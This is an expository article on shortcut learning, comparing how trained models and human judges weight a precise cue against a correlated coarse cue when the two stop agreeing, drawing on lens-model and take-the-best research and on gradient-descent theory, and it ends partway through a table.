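# How AI models that combine precise and coarse cues generalize when the cues stop agreeing

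## Why training data can hide which cue a model uses

A machine-learning model learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer. Most inputs have several properties that could lead to that answer, which psychologists call cues and machine-learning researchers more often call features. In a photograph of a cow, the outline of the animal is one cue and the grass under it is another. The outline is a precise cue because it tracks the answer closely, even when the scenery changes. The grass is a coarse cue, which is easy to use and usually right in an album of farm pictures but only loosely tied to the presence of a cow. A model trained on that album can score about equally well using either cue or a blend of both, so the score doesn't reveal which it uses. Testing the model on a photograph of a cow on a beach can help show this, because the outline is there without the grass. *Shortcut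 Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reports that image classifiers fail on such pictures.

That paper grouped many separate failures under the name shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ. For example, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Language models also learn shortcuts. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) mention heuristics such as preferring option A or agreeing with the user, which reduce error in training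 but cause mistakes in use.

An older line of research, on human judgment, draws on the 1940s ideas of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people perceive things through imperfect cues. *Forms of explanation and why they may matter* recounts how his approach led to Kenneth Hammond's early work on judgment. Brunswik distinguished a cue's validity from its weight. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates the distinction with an observer who guesses a stranger's age. The validity of a cue such as grey hair is how well it goes with actual age in the world, and its weight is how strongly it moves the observer's guess. The two can differ, in a trained model as well as in a person.

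### An invented example

In an invented example, an online shop trains an assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant should grant a refund when the delivery record shows that the parcel never arrived. Customers whose parcel never arrived also tend to write angry messages. In the training set of 1,000 requests, 490 of the 500 customers without a parcel write angrily, compared with 10 of the 500 who received theirs. The rest write calmly.

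The record is right every time, so its validity is 100%. The tone points to the right answer in 980 cases, a validity of 98%. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call validity "predictivity" and distinguish it from "availability", which is how easily a model can extract a cue from the input. A highly valid cue can still be hard for a model to extract. In the shop's data, the record might be one status code inside a long block of order details, while anger shows in every line of the message. Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut" for the more available and less predictive of two features, and treat "spurious feature" as largely a synonym.

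The two cues are also highly redundant, meaning they mostly agree. In the 20 exceptions, called conflict cases, the record and the tone indicate different answers. A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model trained on and the cases it is later given. If a shift lowers agreement from 98% to 60%, a rule that follows the tone drops to 60% accuracy, while a rule that follows the record still scores 100%.

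Developers usually check a model on held-out cases, set aside from the same source as the training data, but this does little to show which cue the model uses. A held-out set of 50 requests has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no conflict cases, and even a very large set would show a gap of only two points, which is easily mistaken for ordinary error. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem with pictures of stars and moons. Shape, number of white pixels and position in the image each separated the two classes, so testing on similar pictures could not distinguish these rules. The simple network they trained had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer indicated shape.

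*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. The researchers changed only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and got models that behaved differently under stress tests in medical imaging, language processing and other fields. They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the unreliable cue improves predictions in training. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, so the best-scoring model had to use it.

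The refund data fit neither description exactly. A model trained on them may still use the tone, even though the record is sufficient on its own and the tone is wrong in 20 cases. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of shortcut learning in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension gave the label exactly, another held a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, on a scale ten times larger, and the rest were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell below 40%, with about 90% accuracy where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and the noise to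 fit the exceptions.

The shop's assistant could do the same by following the tone and memorizing 20 order numbers. Its training accuracy would be 100%, the same as that of an assistant that reads the record. Explaining why gradient-based training tends toward such solutions requires theory.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) count three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break.

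Matton and colleagues give a definition that suits the refund case well. Write Y for the label, S for the shortcut, C for the content of the input that bears on the label, and X for the whole input. Training data and later data may differ in one factor only:

P(Y, S, C, X) = P_train(Y) · P(S | Y) · P_train(C | Y) · P_train(X | C, S)

Here P(S | Y), the chance of each shortcut value given the label, can change in any way, while the three factors marked "train" stay fixed. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its expected loss is the same whatever P(S | Y) becomes, and the best such predictor is the probability of the label given C alone. In the shop, if agreement falls to 60%, the share of angry messages drops from 98% to 60% among customers without a parcel and rises from 2% to 40% among the others, but a rule based on the record stays as accurate as before.

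Matton and colleagues use the same assumptions to derive how much a model that fits the training distribution perfectly would rely on the shortcut. The model's log-odds for a refund equal the log-odds from the content plus a constant for the shortcut value S, ln[P(S | refund due) / P(S | not due)]. For an angry message, that constant is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. When the record settles the answer, its log-odds are infinite, so adding 3.9 makes no difference and an ideal model ignores the tone. If the record were right only 95% of the time, it would contribute ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the ideal model would follow the tone whenever the two conflicted. This second case is a simple example of the structural failure that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

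*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. The shop's angry tone would not qualify, since a perfect record leaves the tone no information to add. The definition seems too narrow here, because Puli and colleagues' model relied on a shortcut that also added no information.

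Li and colleagues instead test the model's behaviour on pairs of inputs that match on one feature and differ on the other. They measure how often the model's answers differ when the true labels match, and how often the answers match when the labels differ. On their scale, an assistant that relies only on tone has a shortcut bias of 1 relative to the record, and one that relies only on the record has a bias of 0. The measure requires cases where the cues conflict, which the training data lack.

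### Three things a shift can do

Matton and colleagues' definition covers a shift in which both cues stay readable and conflict more often. In the shop, this happens if customers who did receive their parcels start to send angry refund requests. The assistant's response then depends on which cue it weights more heavily, and a model can get almost every conflicting case wrong. In one condition tested in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), texture matched the object in every training image. The classifiers scored 98.7% on test images where texture and object matched and 0.5% on images where they conflicted.

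When the courier's data feed breaks and the record field goes blank, a cue is missing rather than in conflict with another. The weight the model gives the record no longer matters, and its decision depends on how it treats the blank. It may fall back on the tone, or it may treat the blank as an entry. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines this kind of change as one in which the underlying distribution of inputs and labels stays the same and only the mechanism that hides values changes. Its motivating case is a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, when between 75.7% and 90.3% of the region's adults had actually had a dose. In the data, an unreported vaccination looked the same as no vaccination. The assistant could likewise treat an empty delivery field as "not delivered"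 and refund everyone.

Having two cues with the same information does not by itself protect a model when one goes missing. Zhou and colleagues work through a case with two identical copies of one quantity. In training, the first copy is almost always missing, so the best linear predictor puts all its weight on the second. If the second copy later goes missing and the first becomes available, the predictor does no better than guessing the average, even though the first copy holds the same information. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that developers can cause such a shift themselves when, to avoid gaps in the data, they build a model with measurements that will be unavailable in use.

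The remaining possibility is that both cues stay in place and one becomes noisier. Drivers start to scan parcels carelessly, and one record in ten is wrong. No field is empty, so nothing flags the change. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied the same problem in medicine, where, for instance, researchers develop a model using body weights measured on a scale and doctors apply it using weights that patients report. In their simulations, such differences disrupted the calibration of the predicted risks and reduced accuracy, sometimes enough to make a model clinically useless. In the shop, the tone is still right 98% of the time and the record only 90%, so an assistant that follows the record now does worse than one that follows the tone, and whether a cue counts as precise depends on the particular shift in the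 data.

### Three kinds of cue user

So far the assistant has mostly followed one cue, but it could also add cues up or switch between them. To add them up, it could score each cue +1 for a refund, −1 against and 0 if blank, and grant a refund when three times the record's score plus the tone's score is positive. To switch, it could use the record for website requests and the tone for phone requests. The table gives each rule's accuracy, assuming that half the requests come through each channel, that conflicts are spread evenly, and that the record-only and switching rules treat a blank record as "delivered". In the last two columns, the tone keeps its 98% validity.

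| Rule | Training mix | Agreement falls to 60% | Record missing | Record wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Tone only | 98% | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| Weighted sum (record 3, tone 1) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Switch by channel | 99% | 80% | 74% | 94% |

In training, the best and worst rules differ by two points. After a shift, the gap can reach 48 points, and the order of the rules changes from column to column, so each event needs its own prediction. On conflict cases, the weighted sum gives the same answers as the record-only rule, because the tone shrinks the sum from 4 to 2 without changing its sign. A tester who looked only at those answers would conclude that the tone had no influence. But when the record is blank, the tone alone determines the answer. The tone would also outweigh an ambiguous entry such as "left with neighbour"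 if that entry counted for a quarter of the usual strength, since the record's 0.75 would be less than the tone's 1. Averaging hides the switching rule, whose 80% combines 100% on the website with 60% on the phone.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when studying people. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, simulated two strategies for choosing between job candidates on three ratings of unequal importance. One added up the weighted ratings. The other used a single rating for each choice, picking the more important ratings more often. The researchers estimated practically the same cue weights from both strategies' choices. The single-rating strategy was less accurate, at 73%, but a variant that skipped ratings on which the candidates barely differed reached 83%. The researchers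 needed response times to distinguish the strategies, and people in their laboratory experiment behaved as if they were adding up the weighted ratings.

Whether a choice reveals the strategy behind it depends on which cases the experimenter presents. In *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, shoppers compared three washing machines. On the hardest screen, a shopper who counts the better features should choose the first machine, one who adds up weighted features should choose the second, and one who goes by the most important feature should choose the third. On the easiest screen, all of them should choose the third machine.

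## Research on human judgment: weighting cues and using simple rules

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to infer from people's judgments alone which cues they use. Anyone who tests a finished AI model faces much the same problem. The psychologists' main tool is the lens model, developed by Brunswik. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues illustrate it in *Brunswik's Lens Model* with a 1955 study by Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation across the ten psychologists was 0.47.

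In the model, the four scores lie between the patient's IQ (the criterion) and the psychologist's estimate, because the psychologist can reach the IQ only through the scores. Each score has a validity, which relates it to the IQ, and a weight, which relates it to the estimate. The psychologists may have reached a correlation of only 0.47 because the scores carry little information about IQ, or because the psychologists weighted them badly or applied their weights unevenly from one patient to the next. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

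### The lens model equation

In 1964 the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published a formula that separates these explanations. A researcher first fits two linear regressions on the same cues X₁ to Xₖ, one for the criterion Yₑ and one for the judgments Yₛ:

Yₑ = βₑ₁X₁ + … + βₑₖXₖ + εₑ

Yₛ = βₛ₁X₁ + … + βₛₖXₖ + εₛ

The β's are the weights that best fit the environment and the judge, and the ε's are whatever the weighted cues leave unexplained. The lens model equation is then

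rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the criterion and its regression prediction. It limits how well anyone can do by adding up these cues.
- Rₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and their own regression prediction.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two regression predictions.
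- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, εₑ and εₛ.

The second term is usually small. It becomes positive when the judge uses valid information that the regressions miss, such as a cue the researcher left out or an interaction between cues.

G compares predictions, not weights. If two cues always rise and fall together, a judge can put all the weight on the wrong one and still have a G of 1.

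### How well people's weights match

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens-model statistics from 78 works written between 1954 and 2006. These covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments, with an average of 19 people per environment making 88 judgments each. Mean achievement was 0.55. Mean G was 0.81 (the median was 0.91), mean Rₛ 0.80, mean Rₑ 0.79 and mean C 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55 because an average of products differs from a product of averages. The 2008 version in *Psychological Bulletin* has 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly.

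People do worse when they aren't taught the task. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded all studies in which participants received feedback or could learn during the task. Across the remaining 49 tasks, achievement averaged 0.39 and G averaged 0.63. Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in study design raised these averages to 0.45 and 0.77. The gap between the two meta-analyses suggests that the 0.81 partly reflects practice on laboratory tasks.

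Karelaia and Hogarth found that people did worse when cues overlapped, even though overlapping cues can stand in for one another. Mean G was 0.89 with uncorrelated cues and 0.76 with highly correlated ones. Part of the difference arises because tasks with more cues also tend to have more redundancy, but redundancy still had a negative effect on G after they controlled for the number of cues. Practice mattered most in the redundant tasks, where the product G·Rₛ, which measures the judge's skill apart from the predictability of the task, averaged 0.46 when people had no chance to learn and 0.83 when they did. Learning made no difference with independent cues. Few of the laboratory studies had much redundancy, though, so this contrast rests on a small and mixed set of tasks.

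People were also inconsistent. Replacing a judge with a regression fitted to that judge's own answers keeps the weights and removes the inconsistency. The expected achievement is then G·Rₑ, which averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. A trained model with fixed parameters and no random sampling is more like the regression than the judge, because it always gives the same answer to the same input.

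### What a shift does to the matching index

Lens-model studies usually measure G in one fixed environment. The calculation below of what happens to G when the cues stop agreeing is a deduction from G's definition, not a published finding.

Let P be the precise cue and T the coarse one, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. The criterion depends only on P, so its regression prediction is a positive multiple of P. A judge who gives weight a to P and weight b to T has the prediction aP + bT. The covariance of this prediction with P is a + bρ, and its variance is a² + b² + 2abρ, so

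G = (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ)

If a judge uses only the coarse cue, a = 0 and G = ρ. If a judge weights both cues equally, G = (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

In the refund assistant example, suppose the record and the tone each take the value +1 or −1, with both values equally common. Then their correlation ρ is twice the rate of agreement minus 1. A correlation of 0.95 means that the cues agree in 97.5% of cases, about as often as in the shop's training data. At a correlation of 0.2 they agree in 60% of cases, and at −0.5 they agree in 25%.

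| Weights on record and tone | G at ρ = 0.95 | G at ρ = 0.2 | G at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (coarse cue only) | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 1 (equal weights) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In the first column, the three judges' achievement is almost indistinguishable. With the average predictability and consistency from the meta-analysis, and C at zero, they would score 0.60, 0.62 and 0.63. A correlation estimated from 88 judgments has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the largest gap between these scores.

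At a correlation of −0.5, the judge who uses only the coarse cue has a negative G, whereas someone who had lost the ability to judge would score around zero. This judge is as skilled and consistent as before but applies the skill to the wrong cue, so the judgments now correlate negatively with the truth. Misgeneralization in trained models has the same form, and a low score alone doesn't distinguish it from a loss of ability.

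The equal-weights judge loses more accuracy than the table shows. As the cues come to disagree, they cancel each other out and their weighted sum varies less, so the same amount of random error makes up a larger share of the variation in the judgments. If the judge's consistency (Rₛ) starts at 0.80, it falls to 0.72 when the cues correlate at 0.2 and to 0.56 when they correlate at −0.5. Achievement then falls from 0.62 to 0.44 at the first correlation and 0.22 at the second.

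The bottom row concerns graded scores, since the 3-to-1 refund assistant loses no accuracy when it answers only yes or no.

### Take-the-best and its rivals

The lens model describes a judge as if every cue entered every judgment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed that people often decide on a single cue. Their rule, take-the-best, applies to questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

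1. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If the person has heard of neither, guess.
2. Otherwise, look up the most valid cue for both cities, for instance whether each has a team in the top soccer league.
3. If one city has a positive value and the other doesn't, choose the positive one and stop.
4. If the cue doesn't separate them, go to the next most valid cue. If no cue separates them, guess.

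A cue's validity here is the share of correct answers among only those pairs that the cue separates. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the soccer cue had a validity of 87% and separated 30% of the pairs. Being the national capital had a validity of 100% but separated only 2%. Even a perfectly valid top cue can therefore settle very few pairs, and take-the-best then makes most choices using cues lower in the order. This fallback is part of how the rule normally works and doesn't require a broken data feed.

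The rule also treats some missing values as if they were negative. When one city has a positive value and the other's value is unknown, step 3 chooses the city with the positive value. An assistant that reads a blank delivery field as "not delivered" makes a similar substitution, with a different default.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared take-the-best with three other rules for choosing between two options on three continuous cues. The single-variable rule uses only the most valid cue. Equal weighting adds up all three cues. The confirmation rule (CONF) goes through the cues until two favour the same option. With three cues this amounts to a majority vote, so the order of the cues doesn't affect the choice. They added a threshold to take-the-best, so that a cue decides only if the options differ on it by more than half a standard deviation.

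The rules differ in what the user must know about the cues. To use take-the-best, the user must know how all the cues rank, while the single-variable rule requires knowing only which cue is best. Equal weighting and CONF need no ranking, but the user must still know which direction each cue points.

In an example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, such rules lead to different choices between the same two cities. A person recognizes both cities. With cues ranked by validity, the person knows that city a has the first cue and lacks the third, and that city b has the second and third and lacks the first and fourth. The person knows none of the other values. Take-the-best picks a. Counting positive values, including recognition, puts b ahead by 3 to 2, and weighting each value by its validity still puts b ahead, by 2.3 to 1.7. If negative values also count against a city, the unweighted scores tie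 and the weighted score is higher for a. Because the person's knowledge is the same throughout, a single answer rules out several strategies.

### Compensatory and non-compensatory weights

The weights determine whether lower-ranked cues can together outweigh the best one. A set of weights is non-compensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 are non-compensatory, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 aren't, because the second and third cues can together outweigh the first.

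When cues take only the values +1, 0 and −1, a weighted sum with non-compensatory weights always gives the same answer as checking the cues in order and stopping at the first that isn't zero. The refund assistant's weights of 3 and 1 are non-compensatory, so its answers to full and blank records can't show whether it adds up the cues or checks them in order. Its answers to ambiguous records can, because the tone may outweigh an ambiguous record in a sum but never in a strict ordering.

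The evidence that people use take-the-best is mixed. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude from their review of experiments that people use strategies like it, but not exclusively. People often keep looking at more cues after finding one that is enough to decide, and they may not know the order of the cues well enough to apply the rule.

### When a simple rule beats regression

A rule that ignores most cues often predicts new cases better than a regression that uses all of them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge and tested each on all 3,403 pairs of German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat five methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a follow-up on 18 more data sets in which take-the-best predicted held-out cases better than equal weighting and regression. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016)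 cites later comparisons in which take-the-best also outperformed nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees on many data sets.

The usual explanation is estimation error. Regression has to learn from the sample how to divide weight between overlapping cues, and when the cues nearly always agree, the sample contains little information about the right division. Take-the-best and equal weighting avoid this problem because, as *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) points out, they use only each cue's relation to the outcome and ignore how the cues relate to one another. Ignoring those relations introduces a consistent error, but it avoids the error that varies from sample to sample when a regression is fitted to little data.

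For the two-cue environment above, we can again deduce from standard regression formulas roughly how many cases regression needs to predict better than equal weights. Suppose the criterion equals P plus noise with variance σ². Estimating the division of weight from n cases adds an expected squared error of about σ²/n to the predictions, while using equal weights adds (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the cues. At the average predictability of 0.79, σ² is about 0.6. If ρ is 0.95, equal weights add an error of 0.025, and regression needs about 24 cases to do better. If ρ is 0.2, they add 0.4, and two cases are enough, although the formula is crude for samples that small.

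A shift multiplies both errors by the same factor. If the correlation between the cues falls from 0.95 to 0.2 after training, the error from equal weights grows sixteenfold, and so does the error from a poor regression estimate of how to divide the weight between the cues. The break-even point therefore stays at 24 cases.

Simple rules don't always do better than more complex methods. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compared a probabilistic version of the rule with logistic regression on four data sets, using 1,000 random splits for each training size. The rule did better on three of them. On the mileage data, by far the largest set, regression did better at every training size except the smallest.

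Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) raise a deeper objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They prove that take-the-best and tallying, a form of equal weighting, are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, meaning an assumption about the weights that data cannot change except through the information the rule itself uses. Ordinary regression is at the other end of the scale of prior strength, and models in between performed better than either extreme. They argue that throwing information away is never optimal, and that the rules succeed because a strong assumption protects against noise. *Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this idea into a method that fits a regression with a penalty for departing from the heuristic's weights. The solution moves towards the heuristic as the penalty increases and away from it as more data are added.

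The objection seems statistically right, and it removes one defence of shortcuts. Simplicity doesn't justify ignoring the precise cue if a model with suitably restrained weights would give the same benefit while still using the cue. The original claim still applies, but only to people who have to decide quickly and can't run any regression.

The benefit of using a simple rule depends largely on choosing the right one. Hogarth and Karelaia converted the achievement of human judges in 54 three-cue environments into the percentage of pairs they would order correctly. Where the true weights were non-compensatory, the average judge would get 67% right and take-the-best 77%, with a maximum of 82%. Where the true weights were equal, the judge would get 72% and equal weighting 80%. Take-the-best's advantage in the non-compensatory environments came from consulting the right cue first, since with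 the cues in random order it also got only 67%.

### How redundancy hides the rule in use

Hogarth and Karelaia also simulated how often the rules make the same choice. They set up 16 environments with three cues each and ran 5,000 trials in each environment. The correlation between cues was 0.1 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the other half. Pairs of rules agreed on 70% to 92% of choices. The table gives the average for five of the six pairs.

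| Pair of rules | Agreement at correlation 0.1 | Agreement at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single variable and equal weighting | 72% | 81% |
| Single variable and CONF | 77% | 83% |
| Take-the-best and CONF | 77% | 85% |
| Take-the-best and equal weighting | 79% | 88% |
| CONF and equal weighting | 86% | 91% |

Redundancy raised agreement between every pair of rules, but predictability hardly affected it. As the environments became noisier, the rules' accuracy fell from around 80% to just over 50%, while their agreement stayed almost constant.

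For the sixth pair, the single-variable rule and take-the-best, the working paper reports agreement of 72% and 81%, and calls such low agreement surprising for two rules that both depend on the best cue. The figures are probably an error. They are identical to those for the single-variable rule and equal weighting in all 16 environments. With the stated threshold, the best cue alone decides about 72% of take-the-best choices, and the two rules must agree on those. They should also agree on at least half of the rest, which gives 86% or more. The overall range of 70% to 92% doesn't depend on this pair.

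For normally distributed cues, the agreement between the single-variable rule and equal weighting can be calculated exactly, including at correlations the simulation did not cover. If the correlation between cues is ρ, the scores of the two rules correlate at r = √((1 + 2ρ)/3), and the rules agree on a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs. Agreement is 72% at ρ = 0.1 and 80% at ρ = 0.5, in line with the simulation. It is 94% at ρ = 0.95 and 58% at ρ = −0.4, not far above the 50% expected from two unrelated rules.

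When two rules usually agree, choosing the wrong one does little harm as long as the cues continue to agree. *Regions of rationality* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006), a companion paper on choices among two or more options, found that sensible rules mostly led to similar choices, but that picking the right one became important where the correlation between cues was low. Agreement also makes it hard to tell which rule a model uses, because only cases where the rules disagree provide evidence. At 94% agreement, a random sample of 100 pairs has about six that could distinguish the single-variable rule from equal weighting. If a shift lowers the correlation between cues, the wrong rule causes more errors and evidence against it becomes more common, often after the model is already in use.

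Two rules can be equally accurate and still make different choices. In one simulated environment with a correlation of 0.5, the single-variable rule and equal weighting each chose correctly 59% of the time but disagreed on 19% of the pairs. Each was right about equally often on those pairs, so the difference would show up only if their answers were compared case by case.

Estimating the cue weights by regression has the same problem. When two cues correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be with independent cues (a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95²)), so a researcher would need roughly ten times as many judgments to measure the weights equally well. Researchers can avoid needing these extra judgments by using cases where the cues vary independently, if they can find or make such cases.

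Whether a cue is redundant also depends on the decision rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that, for take-the-best, a later cue matters only for what it adds in the cases that earlier cues leave undecided. A correlation table for the whole data set doesn't show this. Two later cues may correlate weakly overall yet agree in every case the first cue leaves undecided, or correlate strongly overall yet disagree in those cases. A tester who wants to know what a model will do when the precise cue is missing therefore needs to know the coarse cue's validity in those cases.

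### What carries over to neural networks

In most of the studies of people, unlike in tests of neural networks, researchers fit linear models, usually supply the cues in a short list, and keep the environment fixed.

The lens model equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any two sets of numbers regressed on the same cues, so the judge doesn't have to be linear. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to the answers of language models, where its terms have a different meaning. A low Rₛ usually indicates inconsistency in a person, but a network that always gives the same answer to the same input can also have a low Rₛ if it combines the cues in some way other than a weighted sum.

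Suppose, for example, that the assistant that used the record for website requests and the tone for phone requests gets half its requests through each channel, and that the regression leaves the channel out. The regression then gives the record and the tone equal weights. If the correlation between the cues is 0.2, G and Rₛ are both 0.77, and achievement is their product, 0.6. These statistics would fit an erratic judge who averages the two cues, but the assistant is perfectly regular and never averages them. Karelaia and Hogarth raise a related problem for studies of people. People may use different cues on different trials, as Brunswik believed, but the regression gives one set of weights for all trials.

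The formula for G under a shift applies as it stands to a model whose score is close to a weighted sum of the two cues. For other models, the exact values will be wrong. But even without linearity, if two models give the same answers whenever the cues agree, their scores can differ only in conflict cases, and a shift changes how many of those there are. The agreement simulations used only rules and correlated cues, with no human participants, so they also apply to any system that follows such a rule. Their percentages depend on having three normally distributed cues.

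A more serious limitation is that in most laboratory tasks, the researcher tells participants which cues there are. In studies where participants had to find the cues or read their values for themselves, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13, compared with 0.03 where the cues were given. They took this as a sign that people were using information missing from the researchers' models. A network that receives raw pixels or text always has to find the cues itself. If it uses a cue that nobody has listed, part of that cue's effect shows up in C and part is attributed to whichever listed cue correlates with it. For example, a large weight on the delivery record might reflect the network's use of the courier's name in the next field.

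The human studies offer little direct evidence about shifts because they kept the environment fixed. Lens-model researchers rarely train people on redundant cues and then test them on conflicting ones, and in many of their laboratory tasks the cues weren't redundant to begin with. Brunswik advised sampling test cases from the environment in which people actually judge, but most of these studies didn't follow his advice. The values of G measured in people therefore can't be used to predict how far G would fall in a network, or even in the same people, once the cues diverge.

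The findings about how people learn apply least well to AI models. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that telling people the right answer after each judgment improved their performance, but telling them how the cues relate to the criterion did help. Neural networks learn very well from ordinary supervised training, which gives them only the right answers. The small-sample argument for simple rules is also weaker for a network trained on millions of examples, because it should be easy to estimate how to weight two cues from that much data, even if they conflict in only 2% of cases. Chance errors in a small sample therefore can't explain why such a network would still rely on the coarse cue.

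Take-the-best also assumes that the judge consults the cues in order of validity. A person reading a list of facts about cities has no strong reason to start with a less valid cue, because all the cues are about equally easy to read. But some cues are far more available to a network than others. The lens model has terms for a cue's validity and weight, but none for its availability.

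## Theory of which cue gradient training adopts

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. How far each weight moves depends on both how well its cue predicts the answer (the cue's validity) and how strongly the cue shows up in the input. No step compares the validity of different cues. If two cues always agree, they are equally valid and every division of weight between them fits the data, so something other than validity must determine how the weight is divided.

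Hermann and colleagues make availability measurable by controlling it in the data they build. Each cue starts as a hidden number, which they embed in a 100-dimensional input. They raise a cue's availability by multiplying its number by a larger factor, which represents a stronger signal or one repeated in many places. They lower it by passing the cue through extra nonlinear layers, which a model has to undo. In the refund shop, the tone has a larger factor than the record.

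### Two cues that always agree

A linear model is simple enough to work out by hand. Let y be +1 if a refund is due and −1 if not. The record P equals y. The tone T always agrees with the record but is three times as large, so it equals 3y. The model's score is w₁P + w₂T, and both weights start at zero.

Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), a training step on one example adds this to the weights:

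learning rate × 1/(1 + e^(y·score)) × (yP, yT)

Every training example has yP = 1 and yT = 3, so the two weights grow in the ratio 1 to 3, at any learning rate and for any number of steps. Each cue contributes its weight times its size to the score, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 to 9. On a conflict case the record and the tone contribute with opposite signs, and the model follows the tone because its contribution is larger. The model therefore gets every conflict case wrong despite classifying every training example correctly.

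A cue's size affects its influence twice, first by scaling the gradient that sets the cue's weight and again when that weight multiplies the cue. A coarse cue *a* times as large as the precise one therefore has *a*² times the influence. Longer training doesn't change this ratio, because no training example pushes the weights toward a different split.

### What rare conflict cases change

If the cues agree in only 98% of cases, as in the shop's data, the average push on the tone's weight at the first step is 3 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 2.88, compared with 1 for the record. The contributions of the record and the tone then start in the ratio 1 to 8.64, so 20 conflict cases in 1,000 barely change the first step.

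The conflict cases do alter the end point. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on this kind of loss tends, given unlimited time, towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction of the weights that, for a given length, maximises the lowest score in favour of the right answer. Any weight on the tone lowers the scores of the conflict cases, so the maximum-margin solution puts all the weight on the record.

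Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the journey between these two points. They used the exponential loss e^(−y·score), which behaves much like the logistic loss and is easier to solve. Write r for the record's contribution and c for the tone's. With very small steps, the shop's model obeys

dr/dt = e^(−r) · (0.98e^(−c) + 0.02e^(c))

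dc/dt = 9e^(−r) · (0.98e^(−c) − 0.02e^(c))

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The tone's contribution stops growing when the two terms in the second equation balance, at c = ½·ln(0.98/0.02), or about 1.95. The record's contribution has no such ceiling, but the factor e^(−r) slows it down more and more. Solving the equations gives the following course:

| Time | Record's contribution | Tone's contribution | Score for the right answer on a conflict case |
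|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.76 | −1.44 |
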